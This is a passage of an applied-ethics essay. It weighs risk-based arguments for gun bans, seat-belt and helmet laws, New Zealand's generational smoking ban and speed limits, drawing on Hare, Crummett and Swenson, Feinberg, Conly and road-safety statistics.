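Caspar Hare describes a case with the same structure in which harming an unknown person seems right. In the familiar footbridge problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Most people think you may not push. In Hare's version, all six are inside identical suitcases, so you can't tell who is on the bridge. On your evidence, each person's chance of dying is 5 in 6 if you do nothing and 1 in 6 if you push. Anyone who cared about only one of the six, whichever one it was, would therefore want you to push.

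Hare's main argument begins with a single person, who is in one of six suitcases. Five of the suitcases are on a trolley track and one is on a bridge above it, and you don't know which one she is in. You should push the suitcase off the bridge to stop the trolley, since you will probably save her, just as a surgeon should perform a risky operation that gives a patient her best chance. Now suppose there are six separate tracks like this, each with its own trolley and its own person. Five of the people are on the tracks and one is on a bridge, but you don't know which. You should push at each track, whatever you do at the others, so you should push at all six. You will then save five people and kill one.

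Someone might object that you should stop before you are likely to have killed anybody. Hare answers that nobody thinks surgeons should retire before their chance of having killed a patient becomes too high. The answer is convincing, because stopping early would improve nobody's chances, as with Dougherty's poisoned patients.

In the original footbridge case, the sixth person's body stops the trolley, whereas with six separate tracks, nobody's death saves anyone else. Hare adds a more complicated case to address this difference. Crummett and Swenson don't need that case, because a gun ban doesn't save others by disarming a woman who would have defended herself. They argue that an act generally violates nobody's right to security if, on the available evidence, it gives each person the best chance of staying safe. If they are right, a ban that makes people safer on average is compatible with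 the right of self-defence, even if it doesn't save many times as many lives as are lost because of it.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a newsletter post about Kacper Kowalczyk's later version of the argument, claims that deontologists have no plausible reply. But Huemer's sheriff is a problem for anyone who thinks that improving everybody's chances is always enough. Crummett and Swenson avoid this problem by making a narrower claim, which allows that people may care about fair treatment as well as survival. A villager could therefore object to a system in which the sheriff frames people, even if it makes her safer.

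The comparison with the suitcases has a more obvious difficulty. Pushing improves the chances of the person on each of the six tracks, but taking a woman's gun usually makes her less safe and other people safer. She would be safest if the government disarmed everybody except her.

Crummett and Swenson answer with a case in which Abby and Bob are both under attack. A shotgun is on its way to Abby and a rifle to Bob, but each needs the other's weapon. Each has a 25 per cent chance of surviving if we do nothing and a 75 per cent chance if we swap the guns. If we send both guns to one person, that person has a 90 per cent chance and the other has 5 per cent. Clearly we should swap, even though each half of the swap, taken alone, makes somebody less safe. Abby can't complain that we didn't give her both guns, because that would be unfair to Bob. In the same way, a citizen can't demand to be the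 only person with a gun. This is a good reason to judge the ban as a whole, at least when the government has no evidence that the citizen needs a gun more than others do.

They also argue that losing a gun may make its owner safer by lowering the risk of suicide. They cite one estimate that the suicide rate rises by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent for each percentage point increase in household gun ownership. Huemer leaves suicides out, partly because preventing them protects nobody else's rights. Whether suicides should count depends on when the state may protect people from themselves.

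### People who know they are in danger

The woman with the violent husband knows, in effect, which suitcase she is in. Crummett and Swenson think this makes no difference if the government can't find out. They compare her to an unconscious patient who knows whether she is allergic to a drug. A doctor who doesn't know should give her the drug if it will probably save her, but can't ignore medical records that show an allergy. Similarly, they accept that people who can show a special need for a gun should normally be allowed one. They favour an exemption like David DeGrazia's proposal, which also requires a demanding safety course.

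That exemption could be larger than it sounds. Suppose a country has a million people, and 10,000 of them face a special danger that a gun would help them survive. A ban would lead to 10 more deaths among them and 30 fewer among everyone else. The figures below assume that people in the same position face the same change in risk.

| Group | People | Share in special danger | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented |
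|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 | 30 |
| One violent district | 50,000 | 4% | 2 | 1.5 |
| People with a court order against an abuser | 5,000 | 20% | 1 | 0.1 |

The ban makes people safer on average across the country, but it makes the people with court orders less safe, and the government knows who they are. With these figures, a ban increases the average risk in any group where more than about 3 per cent of people face special danger. In the district, 4 per cent do, so the government would have a reason to exempt all its residents, even though the rest do not. It might still refuse, because a ban protects people mainly by disarming their neighbours, and exempting 50,000 people would put guns back on the same streets. A person with a court order has a better claim to exemption, because exempting 5,000 people scattered across the country would undermine the ban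 much less.

The argument also gives the government an incentive not to find out who is in danger, because it would know of fewer people to exempt if it never checked police reports. A doctor who could easily have checked a patient's records but chose not to couldn't defend herself by saying she didn't know about an allergy. For the same reason, a government that relies on its ignorance should first make a reasonable effort to identify the people in danger, and do so quickly. Ruth Bunnell had forty-five minutes, so a licence that took three months would have been useless to her.

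It is also hard to stop the argument from justifying too much. The philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery that kills healthy people at random and gives their organs to patients who would otherwise die. If each death saves five patients and nobody knows who will fall ill, the lottery improves everyone's chance of survival. Crummett and Swenson discuss a similar case in which the state kills 100 people in medical experiments to prevent 101 deaths from disease. They suggest that a person might have somewhat stronger reasons to avoid being killed by the state than to avoid dying of disease. That would rule out the experiments, but probably not a lottery that saves five people for each one it kills. Anyone who rejects the lottery seems to need a constraint against using people's bodies, even to improve everyone's prospects. The same constraint would explain why Shimp could keep his marrow,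 but it wouldn't protect a gun owner, because the state doesn't use her body to save anyone.

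## May the state protect adults from risks they choose to run?

Crummett and Swenson count suicides among the deaths that a gun ban would prevent, and Huemer leaves them out. The same disagreement affects many other rules, such as seat belt laws, helmet laws and smoking bans, which mostly save the people they restrict. Anyone who thinks the state must not protect competent adults from themselves has to judge these rules without counting most of the lives they save.

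### Sovereignty over one's own life

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him, though others may argue with him or beg him to stop. Gostin and Gostin (2009), in *A Broader Liberty*, find two reasons for this in Mill: people know their own needs and values better than officials do, and choosing for yourself is valuable even when you choose badly. The first reason is a weak objection to seat-belt laws, since officials can safely assume that almost no one wants to hit the windscreen. It is a stronger objection to helmet laws, since a motorcyclist knows better than officials how much she enjoys the wind on her face.

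Mill did allow one kind of interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and we have no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Feinberg built a theory around this exception. He thought the state may protect people from choices that aren't voluntary enough, such as those they make when drunk, threatened or mistaken about the facts. A diner who reaches for a salt shaker full of white poison hasn't chosen to be poisoned. The more serious and permanent the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be before the state must respect it. Philosophers call this kind of protection soft paternalism. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg opposed, overrides fully voluntary choices.

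Feinberg argued that each of us has a kind of sovereignty. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes him as saying that the life a rash person risks "belongs to him and to no one else". He held that sovereignty doesn't come in degrees, so no interference with it could be trivial. A law that makes a willing risk-taker wear a seat belt would therefore violate her sovereignty, even though fastening it takes two seconds.

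Feinberg later softened this view. According to Pope's *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), he conceded by the end of his four-volume work on the criminal law that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though rarely if ever enough to outweigh autonomy. He called the concession trivial, but it seems more important than that. If a person's own good counts for something, a large enough benefit might justify a small enough interference, and opponents of a seat belt law have to show that this isn't such a case.

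The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that officials should stop enforcing seat belt laws, which even many people who dislike paternalism accept. In her view, the plausible exceptions to anti-paternalism don't cover these laws, and arguments about harm to others don't justify them either. Wearing a belt is a light burden, but belt laws also involve fines and police stops, which makes her conclusion easier to accept.

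Feinberg's original theory would condemn a seat-belt law no matter how many lives it saved, provided the people it saved had voluntarily chosen to go unbelted. On his later view, saving more lives would strengthen the case for the law, though probably not enough to justify it. If Flanigan is right that a driver's own safety is the wrong kind of reason for such a law, saving more lives would not answer her objection. Mill is harder to place because he opposed all paternalism toward competent adults who know the risk, but also thought that happiness is what ultimately matters. If the law saved enough people and hardly burdened drivers, his concern for happiness, which was his reason for the rule, would count against applying it here.

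### Would a careful person want to be forced?

Gerald Dworkin, who gave one of the best-known modern defences of paternalism in 1972, thought rational people would agree to some of it in advance. Odysseus agreed to such a restriction when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. Most of us know that we are sometimes lazy or careless, and might sensibly let the state protect us from the consequences. But Dworkin put the burden of proof on the state, and said it must use a method that doesn't restrict liberty if there is one, even if that method is expensive and inconvenient.

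This argument works well for a driver who means to wear a belt and forgets, but less well for someone who has read the statistics and still prefers to go without. She hasn't agreed to anything, and saying that she would if she were rational assumes that she is wrong. Gostin and Gostin, who support paternalism, call this way of defending it "ultimately a losing argument".

Arneson argues, without relying on anyone's consent, that no right can be absolute, because any right can protect something very small. A property right can cover a spare shirt button, and the right not to be killed forbids shooting someone who is falling from a skyscraper and would hit the ground two seconds later. In the same way, the right to run your own life protects against both a seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates almost every important choice. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to treat the two alike.

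Feinberg could try to explain the belt law without paternalism. If many people leave their belts off through ignorance or thoughtlessness, the law can be meant to protect them, and its effect on the few who really prefer the risk is a side effect. Arneson tests this reply with a law that makes hikers wear bright red in the hunting season. He imagines that every hiker knows the danger and that some young people dress to blend in because they enjoy the risk. They are insured for their injuries, and the hunters who might shoot them won't feel guilty. The only remaining reason for the law is to spare the hikers their own suffering, yet Arneson still thinks the law is obviously sensible.

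Many people will agree with Arneson, though agreeing is easy because his example involves a pastime that few readers value. Mountaineers also accept a high risk of death for a thrill. A ban on climbing dangerous peaks would save lives, but most of us would object to it. Arneson can answer that climbing is worth far more to climbers than dull clothing is to hikers. But then the state has to decide which risks are worth taking, and Feinberg did not want it to make that judgement.

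Arneson also points out that people differ in how well they choose, often through no fault of their own, so a rule that leaves everyone alone is much better for some people than for others. This is a good reply to the idea that anti-paternalism treats everybody equally, but it doesn't give officials a way to tell bad choosers from people with unusual tastes.

### Conly's four tests

The philosopher Sarah Conly tries to avoid judging people's tastes. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, starts with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he won't believe you, you should grab his arm. She thinks people make similar mistakes all the time, because they reason badly about how to get what they want. Telling them the facts often isn't enough. A motorcyclist can know the statistics and still not "really appreciate" what life with a brain injury would be like.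 Conly would let the state coerce people for their own good if a law passes four tests:

- It prevents something that conflicts with people's own long-term goals.
- It works.
- Its benefits are greater than its costs, including psychological costs.
- It is the most efficient way to get the result.

Her easiest case is New York City's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants. These fats raise the risk of heart disease, and no one has a particular taste for them, which makes the case almost too easy. A year of asking restaurants to stop using them had no effect on overall use. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from about half to under 2 per cent.

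Helmets are a better test of her view. Most riders want to stay alive and able to think, helmets help them do so, and a law is cheap. But a rider who values riding bareheaded more than a slightly longer expected life isn't making a mistake about her goals, so for her the law fails Conly's first test. Conly could reply that a law has to be the same for everybody and that few riders are like this. That defence is reasonable, but it means the law restricts some riders for the benefit of others who make mistakes, instead of helping every rider get what she wants.

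Conly's fourth test also conflicts with Dworkin's rule about alternatives. Dworkin would prefer persuasion even when it is expensive. Conly thinks people might sometimes prefer a simple ban to being "constantly hectored", and she would use whichever method has the greatest benefit after subtracting its drawbacks. This seems right for seat belts, which people soon stop noticing, though a legislature could easily underestimate how much a ban bothers people who aren't used to it.

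### Adding up the wearers

Gostin and Gostin think both sides go wrong by asking what each individual wants. They say a public health law aims to make the population healthier and saves statistical lives. Seat belt laws save thousands of people a year, even though a belt rarely helps any particular person. They think that if the burden on each person is reasonable compared with the benefit, the state should at least be open to such a law even though it is paternalistic. Like Silva and colleagues, they think better health gives people more freedom.

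However, the total doesn't resolve the objection of the woman who doesn't want to wear a seat belt. One driver's belt has almost no effect on other drivers, so if the state may not force her to protect herself, it is hard to see why thirty million other people being in the same position would change that. Counting the population is more useful for showing how many careless people the law would protect for each person whose considered choice it would override. That ratio matters because officials can't tell the two groups apart, so the law has to apply to both.

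None of these defenders would support a belt law that saved nobody and prevented no injuries. A tenfold increase in lives saved can strengthen all their arguments, depending on its source. In the country from the earlier comparison with stay-at-home orders, a belt law binds 30 million people and saves 2,000 a year, or one in 15,000. If belts became ten times as effective at saving lives, the law would save one in 1,500. Dworkin would find it easier to argue that a rational driver would agree to it, and it would pass Conly's cost test by a wider margin. If the population instead grew to 300 million, the law would save 20,000 people, but each driver would get the same benefit as before, so Arneson would have no stronger reason to coerce any one of them. Gostin and Gostin could point to a larger total, though the law would also bind ten times as many people. Saving more lives therefore strengthens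 the case for a paternalistic law mainly when each person benefits more.

### Who pays for the ambulance?

Supporters of safety laws often try to avoid the argument about paternalism by pointing to costs that fall on others. The classic statement comes from *Simon v. Sargent*, in which a federal court upheld Massachusetts' helmet law in 1972. A motorcyclist claimed that the state had no business protecting him from himself. In a passage that Gostin and Gostin quote, the judges said they couldn't understand how he could think "that only he himself is concerned". After a crash, they wrote, "society picks the person up off the highway", takes him to a public hospital, pays him unemployment compensation if he loses his job, and may support his family if he never works again.

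Those costs are real, but Gostin and Gostin object that nearly every risky activity imposes some cost on others, so this argument would "swallow up" the harm principle. They report that treating obesity-related illness in America cost $75 billion in 2003, and that taxpayers fund about half of all medical spending. If the cost of an ambulance justifies a helmet law, the cost of treating diabetes could justify telling people what to eat.

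A defender could accept this and reply that costs to others are only one reason for a rule, which liberty can outweigh. Controlling everyone's meals would interfere with daily life much more than requiring helmets does. That reply is sensible, but the important question is then still how much liberty each rule takes away, as it was before anyone mentioned the cost of the ambulance.

The cost argument can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a helmet law saves ten people a year, but all ten survive with serious brain injuries and need $1 million each in public care. The law costs taxpayers about $10 million. Someone who supported it only to save public money would have to call for its repeal, although most people would think saving ten lives was the best thing about it. The example is extreme, since helmets also prevent many expensive injuries, but it shows that the cost to taxpayers isn't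 what most supporters care about.

If helmet laws were meant only to spare others the cost of riders' injuries, a state could let riders go without helmets as long as they paid for their own care. Florida and Michigan tried something like this when they weakened their laws. Florida required bareheaded riders to carry at least $10,000 of medical insurance, and Michigan $20,000. Treating a serious brain injury can cost many times as much. A state could require more coverage, but anyone who would still want the law if riders were fully insured has another reason, probably the rider's own safety.

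The effect on families is harder to insure against. A parent who dies leaves children who never accepted the risk. But that reason applies equally to a parent who climbs mountains, and it doesn't apply to a rider with no dependants. Gostin and Gostin think courts and scholars use such arguments to disguise the main purpose of these laws, which is to protect the person they restrict.

### What happens when helmet laws go

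Researchers have had many chances to study the effects of motorcycle helmet laws because American states have changed them so often. The federal government once withheld some highway money from states that didn't require every rider to wear a helmet, and by 1975 all but three states had such a law. The government dropped the penalty in 1976, and states began to weaken their laws. By April 2026 only 17 states and the District of Columbia required every rider to wear a helmet, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* (2026). Another 30 states required helmets for some riders, usually young ones, and Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire had no requirement.

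Florida exempted insured riders aged 21 and over from its helmet law in July 2000. Motorcyclist deaths there rose by 81 per cent, from 515 in 1997–99 to 933 in 2001–03. That increase exaggerates the effect of the exemption, because motorcycling was becoming more popular. The death rate among riders in crashes is a better measure, because it removes most of the effect of extra riding. It rose by about a quarter, from 30.8 per 1,000 in 1998–99 to 38.8 in 2001–02, though a change in the kinds of crashes or in how many minor ones the police recorded could have affected it.

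Michigan made a similar change in April 2012. Researchers compared police and hospital records from before and after the change, and found that helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 93 to 71 per cent. The share of injured riders in trauma centres with head injuries rose from 43 to 50 per cent, and the share needing brain or skull surgery rose from 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. The IIHS, a road-safety research institute funded by insurers, reports that the average insurance payment for injuries to motorcyclists rose by 40 per cent. But the share of riders in crashes who died hardly changed, going from 3.3 to 3.2 per cent.

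That last result is weak evidence that helmets don't save lives, though opponents of helmet laws could cite it. The federal road-safety agency estimates that a helmet reduces a rider's risk of dying in a crash by about 37 per cent. If that is right, the fall in helmet use should have increased deaths per crash by about 13 per cent. In a state where roughly 120 motorcyclists die in a year, this is about 15 more deaths, and the yearly total can easily change by that much by chance. The study could therefore have missed a real effect on deaths. Head injuries are more common, so a change in them is easier to detect.

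IIHS's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows* (2024) estimates that 22,058 fewer motorcyclists would have died from 1976 to 2022 if every state had required all riders to wear helmets. That is about 470 a year, or 11 per cent of all motorcyclists who died in crashes over the period. Even if lost organ donations offset a third of those lives, the laws would still have saved many people on net, so they easily pass premise 1.

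### The bill to end Washington's helmet rule

In 2026 Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana, both Republicans, introduced the Ride in Freedom Act, which would bar Washington, D.C. from requiring motorcycle helmets. Fox 5 DC's *New bill in Congress could repeal DC's motorcycle helmet law* (2026) reports that the House version went to the Oversight Committee. A vice-president of the Motorcycle Riders Foundation, which supports the bill, told the station that riders who come to the capital to lobby must obey a helmet law their home states may not have, and that the District especially should offer "freedom of choice".

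Van Orden rides a Harley-Davidson and, according to his spokeswoman, sees a motorcycle as "a symbol of freedom" (Carscoops, *A Harley-Riding Congressman Is Trying To Kill D.C.'s Helmet Rule*, 2026). She told NOTUS (*Home Rule Meets Helmets*) that D.C. was a good place to start because the federal government had once used highway money to push states to pass helmet laws. Changing the rule there would open a larger debate about the federal government's role. The American Motorcyclist Association, which opposes helmet mandates, says helmets alone don't keep riders safe. The IIHS estimate shows that this is true, but a helmet law can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent every death.

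Opponents of repeal appeal to both safety and democracy. In November, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said in *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle Helmet Requirement in DC* (2026) that 68 motorcyclists had died in the District in ten years, including seven so far in 2026. The group asked Congress not to repeal a proven safety rule or take away the elected city government's power to protect residents and visitors. The office of Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transportation committee, called the bill "unserious and unsafe".

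The local death figures are poor evidence for either side. Deaths rose from two in 2025 to at least seven in 2026, but the helmet law was in force in both years, and Carscoops notes that the city's data don't show who was wearing a helmet. Carscoops also reports that in states that don't require helmets for all riders, 51 per cent of the riders who died in 2023 had no helmet, compared with 10 per cent in states that do. This shows that people obey helmet laws, but not that helmets work, because the same gap would appear even if helmets did nothing. The evidence from Florida is more useful. If repeal increased deaths in D.C. by a quarter, fewer than two more riders would die there each year.

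D.C. has no voting representation in Congress, so its residents have good reason to resent Congress overruling their council. This argument about democracy would apply equally if Congress imposed a helmet law that the council had rejected. Someone who accepts Feinberg's theory would say that the council has no right to govern a rider's head either, but that is an objection to the helmet law itself, whichever body made it.

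### Why nobody fights for the right to fly unbelted

Dislike of paternalism doesn't explain the history of opposition to safety rules. If it did, rules that protect only the person they restrict would have met the most resistance, and rules that protect others the least. But the American army's first aircraft had a seat belt by 1910, the United States required belts for airline passengers in 1926, and hardly anyone has ever demanded to fly without one. Builders of the Golden Gate Bridge had to wear hard hats in the 1930s. Some workers find them uncomfortable, but no organised movement has fought them.

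Drink-driving laws protect other people, yet they met much more resistance. In the 1970s American juries often acquitted drunk drivers because so many jurors had themselves driven after drinking. Attitudes changed in the 1980s, when campaigners drew attention to the victims, especially children. Critics then objected to how the laws were enforced. In 1993 an American legal scholar called police checks for drunk drivers "fascist-like", and several states still don't allow random checks. People have also smashed speed cameras, usually complaining that governments use them to raise money.

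Opponents of safety rules have sometimes defended a freedom that the people concerned didn't want. When Britain proposed in 1880 to make employers compensate injured workers, critics said the bill would weaken workers' self-reliance, but most miners wanted the compensation. Thomas Knowles, who opposed the bill in Parliament, had coal-mining interests and complained that the value of his mines had halved.

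This history is good evidence of why people object. They seem to accept rules more easily where they already follow instructions, such as on a plane, on a building site or in an army, and to resist rules that change an old habit. If a man wants to drive home drunk, his appeal to freedom shouldn't count as an objection to paternalism just because he calls the law a "nanny state" measure. We should ask whom the law protects before deciding which argument he needs to answer.

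But the history doesn't refute anti-paternalism. A principle may be true even if people apply it inconsistently or don't hold it at all. An anti-paternalist could also point to differences between the examples. A passenger buys a ticket from an airline that sets conditions, and an unbelted passenger can injure others in turbulence. A construction worker can usually look for another job, though not always easily, whereas a motorcyclist has no alternative to public roads.

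More important, objections often fade. Car seat belts were controversial in many countries in the 1970s and 1980s, but wearing them is now an ordinary habit. If people soon stop minding a rule, its psychological cost is smaller than early protests suggest, which strengthens the case under Conly's third test. But people can also get used to unjust rules. Fading protest is evidence that a rule feels less burdensome, which doesn't answer Feinberg, because his objection didn't depend on how burdensome a rule feels.

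### A smoking ban that depends on your birthday

A seat-belt law takes away something few people want, but many smokers want cigarettes very much, and smoking kills about half of those who don't quit. In December 2022 New Zealand passed a law that would have stopped shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It would also have required cigarettes to contain very little nicotine and cut the number of shops allowed to sell them from about 6,000 to 600. A new government repealed these measures in February 2024, before they took effect. In November 2024 the British government introduced its Tobacco and Vapes Bill, which used the same birth date, with the sales ban to start on 1 January 2027.

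News reports about the repeal repeated an estimate that New Zealand's law could save up to 5,000 lives a year. Smoking kills roughly that many New Zealanders each year, so the law couldn't have saved so many until nearly all deaths from past smoking had already happened. The generational ban would have taken especially long to save lives, because the people it covered were still children.

Public health researchers simulated the parts of the law separately and together. In their simulation, the whole package would give people alive in 2020 about 594,000 more years of healthy life over their remaining lifetimes. Cutting nicotine alone would produce 97 per cent of this gain, and the generational ban alone 12 per cent. The shares overlap because someone who never starts smoking can't benefit twice. The 12 per cent probably understates the ban's value, since it leaves out people born later and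 the researchers discounted future benefits at 3 per cent a year, so a healthy year gained in 50 years' time counts for less than a quarter of one gained now. Even so, a person who supports the generational ban because of the headline number of lives is crediting it with the effects of other measures.

Feinberg would have allowed a higher cigarette tax, even one meant to stop people from harming themselves, because he ruled out paternalism only in the criminal law. Conly asks why making cigarettes too expensive to buy is acceptable if making them illegal isn't, since both can stop a person from smoking. The comparison is strongest for poor smokers, because richer smokers can still pay the tax and so keep an option that a ban would take away.

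### Does addiction make the choice less free?

Conly supports banning cigarettes for everyone. She says most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke, and that if education were enough, there would be no new smokers. If a smoker wants to quit and can't, stopping her from buying cigarettes may help her do what she already wants. Her case is also the easiest one for soft paternalism, because her craving makes each purchase less voluntary.

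But a generational ban doesn't help her. It lets people who are already addicted keep buying cigarettes and bans sales to people who mostly haven't started. This makes it much kinder than sudden prohibition, since hardly anyone has to go through withdrawal. But it also means the argument from addiction has to be about a choice people make before they are addicted.

Arneson describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, even though they know that older smokers usually regret it. On Feinberg's theory, their later regret doesn't make the choice involuntary, because each person now has authority over her own future. So if young smokers understand what they are choosing, the soft paternalist can't support the ban.

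Many smokers probably don't understand the risk they are taking. It is easy to know that nicotine is addictive and still expect to quit in a year or two. Because addiction and lung cancer are so hard to reverse, Feinberg's own standard also requires a more voluntary choice than it would for a haircut. Mill's view of slavery suggests another reason for a ban. He thought the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Smoking is less binding than slavery, since millions of people have quit. But a ban that prevents an addiction protects some of the smoker's future autonomy, which is more than a seat belt law does for a driver who would survive without a belt.

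All of this supports restricting smoking by young adults better than it supports a lifetime ban. Someone who wants her first cigar at 45 may fully understand the risk. A higher age limit, such as 25, would protect most young people from a habit they might regret and let older adults decide for themselves. Supporters of a permanent ban would need to show how many people would start smoking after that age, since that determines whether the limit would save nearly as many lives.

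### Two 40-year-olds at the counter

In 2050, under a generational ban with New Zealand's cut-off date, a shop could sell cigarettes to a person born on 31 December 2008 but not to one born the next day. Both would be 41 for nearly the whole year. An ordinary age limit also treats people differently on a given day, but everyone gets the same freedom after waiting the same number of years. Under the generational ban, the younger person never gets that freedom. She can object both to losing cigarettes and to a law that treats her as less fit to decide than someone with the same experience and judgement.

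Supporters can answer that any gradual change has to draw a line somewhere, and that this one spares existing smokers. That is a good reason for a transition, but it better supports exempting people who already smoke than exempting everyone born before a certain date. A state could register current smokers and let only them buy tobacco. Adults who had never smoked would then have the same rights regardless of when they were born, though smokers might hate having to register and teenagers might start smoking early to get on the list.

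How serious the inequality is depends partly on whether the ban is good for the people it covers. If it saves them from an addiction most would regret, the older group is treated worse, because the state has left it unprotected. But if adults have a right to smoke, the younger group is treated worse, because it has lost a right that the older group keeps. We can't settle the complaint about equal treatment without first deciding what we think of paternalism.

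The New Zealand government also argued that the law would encourage an illegal market. This is a fair worry, and Conly cites Prohibition as proof that a ban can fail. But a ban can still save lives even if some people buy illegally. Suppose 5,000 people born in a particular year would otherwise become smokers and half of them would die from it. If 40 per cent still smoke illegally, the ban prevents 1,500 deaths instead of 2,500. Violence and unsafe products would have to kill another 1,500 people for each birth year for the ban to save no lives overall. Fewer deaths than that would still weaken the case for the ban, especially if the victims never smoked.

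A generational ban would probably create less illegal trade at first than banning cigarettes for everyone, because most existing customers could still buy them in shops. A 19-year-old could also ask a slightly older friend to buy cigarettes, which would weaken the ban without giving gangs any money. As the covered generation grew older, there would be fewer legal buyers, and illegal sellers' share of the market could rise. High tobacco taxes also encourage smuggling, so it is more useful to compare a ban with the taxes or age limits that a government would otherwise use.

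## How has the argument fared on speed limits and car technology?

Speeding drivers can kill other people, whereas smokers mostly endanger themselves. The harm principle therefore permits speed limits, and few opponents of low limits deny this, but it doesn't determine which limit a government should choose. Cars also kill people at 30 mph, so if any risk to others justified a restriction, a state could ban driving altogether. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, most philosophers treat driving as a clear example of a risk that people may impose on others, and would reject a theory that forbade it. The remaining dispute is over how many deaths a lower limit prevents and how much time is worth losing to prevent them.

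### Fifty-five miles an hour

In 1974 the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph, mainly to save fuel. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstate highways, and in 1995 it repealed the national limit.

*Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) examines the 1987 change in speed limits. Drivers went about 2.5 mph (4 per cent) faster, but the fatality rate rose by about 35 per cent. In the 21 states that raised the limit and had complete data, people saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each extra death. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 prices, or roughly $3 million today.

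The two economists treated this figure as an upper limit on the value of a statistical life in those states. If a state accepts one more death in return for $1.54 million worth of time, it can't value preventing that death at more than $1.54 million. This reasoning holds only if legislators knew roughly how many people would die and chose as their residents would have. This is doubtful, because experts were still arguing about whether the 55 mph limit saved lives at all.

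One critic of the limit calculated that on rural interstates it cost about 250 years of extra driving for each life it saved. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's 125,000 hours come to only 14 years. To see how two estimates can differ so much, we can work out the trade from its parts:

hours saved per extra death = *M* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) ÷ *D*

*M* is the number of miles driven, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the average speeds before and after the limit goes up, and *D* is the number of extra deaths. Suppose people drive a billion miles a year on a state's rural interstates and 14 of them die. At 62.5 mph the driving takes 16 million hours, and at 65 mph it takes about 15.4 million, so the higher speed saves about 615,000 hours. If deaths rise by 35 per cent, 4.9 more people die, and drivers save about 126,000 hours per extra death, almost exactly the published estimate. The other rows change one or both assumptions.

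| Average speed before and after | Rise in deaths | Hours saved | Extra deaths | Time saved per extra death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 to 65 mph | 35% | 615,000 | 4.9 | 14 years |
| 62.5 to 65 mph | 9% | 615,000 | 1.3 | 56 years |
| 55 to 65 mph | 28% | 2.8 million | 3.9 | 81 years |
| 55 to 65 mph | 9% | 2.8 million | 1.3 | 253 years |

Much of the gap could come from different assumptions about how much the limit affects driving speed. Someone who thinks raising the limit from 55 to 65 mph makes people drive 10 mph faster will credit the higher limit with over four times as many hours saved as someone who thinks most drivers were already ignoring the lower one.

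The rest comes from the number of deaths. The critic who arrived at 250 years found that the death rate was reliably linked to how much drivers' speeds differed, but not to their average speed. If that is right, a limit that half the drivers ignore could be dangerous, because cars doing 55 share the road with cars doing 70. Two experts, Godwin and Kulash, judged that the limit was saving about 3,000 lives a year in the 1980s. Their critic replied that this couldn't be checked, because nobody had collected the necessary data in 1974.

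Later researchers found that speed itself matters. Access Magazine reports that Kara Kockelman and colleagues in Texas estimated that a crash is 3 per cent more likely on a road with a 65 mph limit than on one with a 55 mph limit, and 24 per cent more likely to kill somebody. Together these mean 28 per cent more deaths (1.03 × 1.24). The magazine also reports that Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the repeal of the national limit. That is about 1,100 a year, or roughly 3 per cent of American road deaths at the time. The rise on the roads where limits went up could have been much larger, because most road deaths happen on other roads.

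Ashenfelter and Greenstone's estimate is probably the best of these for the 1987 change, because it compares roads where the limit rose with roads where it didn't. But a 35 per cent rise in deaths is surprisingly large for a 4 per cent rise in speed. A common rule of thumb in road safety is that deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, which would give only 17 per cent. With a 17 per cent rise, drivers in the example above would save about 260,000 hours, or 30 years, for each extra death.

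Whether the higher limit is justified can depend on which estimate we use. If drivers save 125,000 hours per death, then at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, each hour would have to be worth $114 to justify the higher limit, which is far more than most people earn in an hour. If they save 250 years per death, an hour would have to be worth about $6.50. We can also compare the time directly. A victim with 40 years left loses about 350,000 hours of life, which is nearly three times what other people save on the first estimate but about a sixth of what they save on the second. One analyst who added up the years lost to deaths, injuries and delays found that the 65 mph limit lost people at least as much time as it saved them.

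### Which roads?

A single national limit also ignores the differences between roads. *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit* completed the calculations from a major 1984 study by a National Research Council committee, and separated rural interstates from all other roads. Saving a life with the 55 mph limit cost much more on rural interstates than elsewhere, and more than saving one with other road-safety measures. These are wide, divided roads where people travel long distances and nobody walks, so a lower limit adds a lot of travel time and protects few bystanders. The critic who calculated the 250 years added that the police could save more lives by enforcing other safety rules than by catching people doing 60 on an empty highway.

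The results are very different on local streets. *A Health Impact Assessment of a Proposed Bill to Decrease Speed Limits* predicted that lower limits on local roads in Massachusetts would prevent 18 deaths, 1,239 injuries and 2,219 crashes a year. This would save up to $210 million in medical bills and lost work, more than the cost of the extra travel time and fuel. The savings don't separately include the value of the lives saved, which would add $256 million at $14.2 million per life. The bill hadn't become law, so the prediction relied on models and earlier studies, but it is consistent with what an ex ante contractualist would expect on streets where children walk.

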